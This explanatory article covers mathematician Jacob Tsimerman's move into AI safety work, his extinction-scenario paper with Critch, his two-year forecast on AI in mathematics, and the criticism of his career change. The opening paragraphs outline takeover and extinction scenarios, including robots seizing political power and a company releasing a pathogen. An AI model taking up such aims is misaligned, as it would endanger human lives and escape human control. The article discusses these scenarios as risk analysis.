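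The classification depends on who, if anyone, intended to kill. If nobody did, the event is unintentional. Otherwise the intention came from a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. A scenario that fits several of these five categories goes into the first one it matches. An intention to kill only some people still counts if almost everyone dies as a result.

In the unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights and take over most work, then most political power. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the scenario about states, governments program "red lines" into fleets of armed drones. One violation triggers an automatic response that crosses another country's red line, and so on. Leaders who try to undo this look weak to their own voters.

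In the institutional scenario, governments are at war with robotics companies that can mine, manufacture and defend themselves without outside help. One company develops a pathogen and a vaccine, planning to protect its staff and use the vaccine to bargain for their safety. It releases the pathogen, the bargaining fails, and most humans die. The scenario about individuals starts with people committing atrocities for entertainment in realistic simulated worlds. Eventually, a real wish to destroy humanity becomes more common.

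The five categories cover every case because of how Critch and Tsimerman define them, so their completeness is not evidence of how likely any of them is. Readers have to judge that from the scenarios themselves. Critch and Tsimerman also deliberately leave out solutions, because any way of preventing such an event gives somebody the power to prevent it, and who should have that power was outside the paper's scope.

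In an interview before the award, Tsimerman said there was a good chance that AI would lead to human extinction, and that he would support a pause in AI development but doubted it would happen. In late July he welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called on the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. He also wants strict testing of every new model under international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, according to Ultracold's *WORLD’S BEST MATHEMATICIANS DISCUSS AI WITH ME*, a newsletter by a journalist who interviewed him for New Scientist.

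### Why he thinks safety needs proofs

Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that the stakes are so high that "we need a very high level of assurance". He thinks mathematicians can help explain how systems of many AI agents behave, and can prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. Unlike a test, which covers only the situations somebody tried, a theorem covers every case that satisfies its hypotheses. The Pila–Wilkie theorem, for example, applies even to definable sets that nobody has examined.

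For a neural network, the difficulty is finding hypotheses that are both true and useful. Tsimerman calls a trained network a "pile of numbers" and asks how to extract from it what the system has learned and how it makes decisions. "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence," he told Be Giant, adding that mathematicians are used to working on things they do not yet understand. In a 30 November opinion piece for Time, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argues that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously. This research programme has not yet produced a theorem comparable to those behind the medal.

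Tsimerman has said that the best place to work on AI safety is inside a machine learning lab. Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026) gives computing power and pay as further reasons to work at a company. It says that a single large experiment can cost tens of millions of dollars, while a university group's annual computing budget is at most a few million. It puts annual pay at $500,000 to $1.5 million for senior scientists at leading AI companies and $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. Tsimerman himself gives the risks of AI as his reason. He told New Scientist that he has not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics but feels compelled to do it.

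### The two-year forecast

In a Quanta Magazine profile published on the day of the award, Tsimerman predicted that AI would be "better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". In the earlier interview, he had said that AI might be better at proving given statements in two years, and better at everything in mathematics, including choosing problems, in perhaps five. He stressed that both dates were very uncertain.

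Huxiu calls an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős the immediate trigger for Tsimerman's move, although his paper with Critch had appeared the year before. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among $n$ points in the plane, the number of pairs at distance exactly 1 grows more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who checked the disproof. According to Huxiu, he had once tried the same approach and given up because it was taking too long.

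Other mathematicians at the Congress disagreed with Tsimerman. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Yu Deng, another of the 2026 medallists, who expects mathematicians to supply new theories and ideas while AI fills in technical details. Deng says mathematicians will redefine what counts as a detail as AI improves. Several others thought that AI would not be good at building theories. Tsimerman answered that people had made similar predictions before, first that AI would speak but never do mathematics, then that it would win contests but never do research. That record is a good reason to doubt claims about what AI can't do, though it doesn't prove that AI has no limits. Greg Burnham, who studies AI capabilities at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the evidence so far fits either outcome.

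By early December 2026, less than five months of the two years had passed. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and in August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. By September OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, as Menale (2026) notes in *Perché una Medaglia Fields decide di lavorare per OpenAI*. The 722 papers that Palazzolo describes in *How OpenAI Beat Math* followed in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI had arguably overtaken mathematicians at proving or refuting statements that people had already posed, well before Tsimerman's deadline, though the general Zilber–Pink conjecture was still open. These results are weaker evidence for his broader claim, because humans had chosen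 all the famous problems among them.

### Criticism and replies

The German magazine Spektrum reported that Tsimerman's withdrawal from mathematical research drew harsh criticism, including the complaint that it wastes his talent. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Cohen, however, writes that Tsimerman is not leaving mathematics, because he wants to apply its formal language and methods of verification to AI. These descriptions can both be right, since the research he has moved away from is in number theory and geometry. Whether the move wastes his talent depends on whether AI safety turns out to have problems on which a mathematician of his kind can make progress.

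The journalist behind Ultracold raised a different objection, that talk of AI's dangers makes the technology sound powerful, which helps the companies that sell it. When she challenged Tsimerman on the "doomy" language common in the field, he asked whether she would also criticise someone who warned about nuclear weapons. She found the analogy imperfect and remained unsure that AI could kill everyone, but she came away more convinced that it needs regulation. His reply defends the language but does not address the commercial point, since a sincere warning can still be good for business.

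Critics also worry about the wider movement of mathematicians into AI companies. Ken Ono, a number theorist, gave up a chair at the University of Virginia in December 2025 to join Axiom Math. Huxiu warns that such moves could shrink the next generation of university mathematicians, shift important research into private laboratories that publish little, and further marginalize subjects with no link to AI. MAISI plans to host visitors for a semester and publish quickly, which would avoid some of these problems. However, Tsimerman has not presented the institute as an answer to these critics, and its plans do not change what OpenAI publishes.

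Part of the dispute is about what mathematics is for. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) quotes a mathematician named Weinreich calling for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", including academic posts reserved for people who avoid AI. Terence Tao uses AI but fears a time when a major result has a verified proof that no human can understand. The Leiden Declaration, which draws on many mathematicians' concerns, lists values of mathematical research that AI threatens and recommends ways to protect them. Tsimerman discussed his disagreements with parts of it on TOE, where he also spoke of grieving over the change. In May he had written that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving and might stop if that disappeared.

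### Students and co-authors

Tsimerman changed his approach to taking graduate students before the award. Quanta Magazine reports that he has stopped taking them because they might spend years preparing for a career that no longer exists. Cohen says only that he stopped taking students who were not engaging with AI. Tsimerman's own remark supports Cohen's account. He said he would not know what to do with a mathematics student who was "not very AI motivated". At the press conference he still advised young people to keep learning and to engage with AI, though he expected the profession to change so much that it would not "exist the way it exists right now".

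He also spends less time on classical mathematics. Instead of mathematics conferences, he now organises events meant to prepare mathematicians for AI. In July he was compiling a list of resources for those who want to move into the field. The day after the announcement, he told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity from the medal to steer people towards AI safety.

Tsimerman has not said that he will give up his joint projects, which make up almost all of his recent work. If he has less time for them, his co-authors could probably continue because they are experts in the same methods, but none of them has announced a plan to do so. One unfinished project is his work with Arul Shankar on the 2-torsion of cubic fields.
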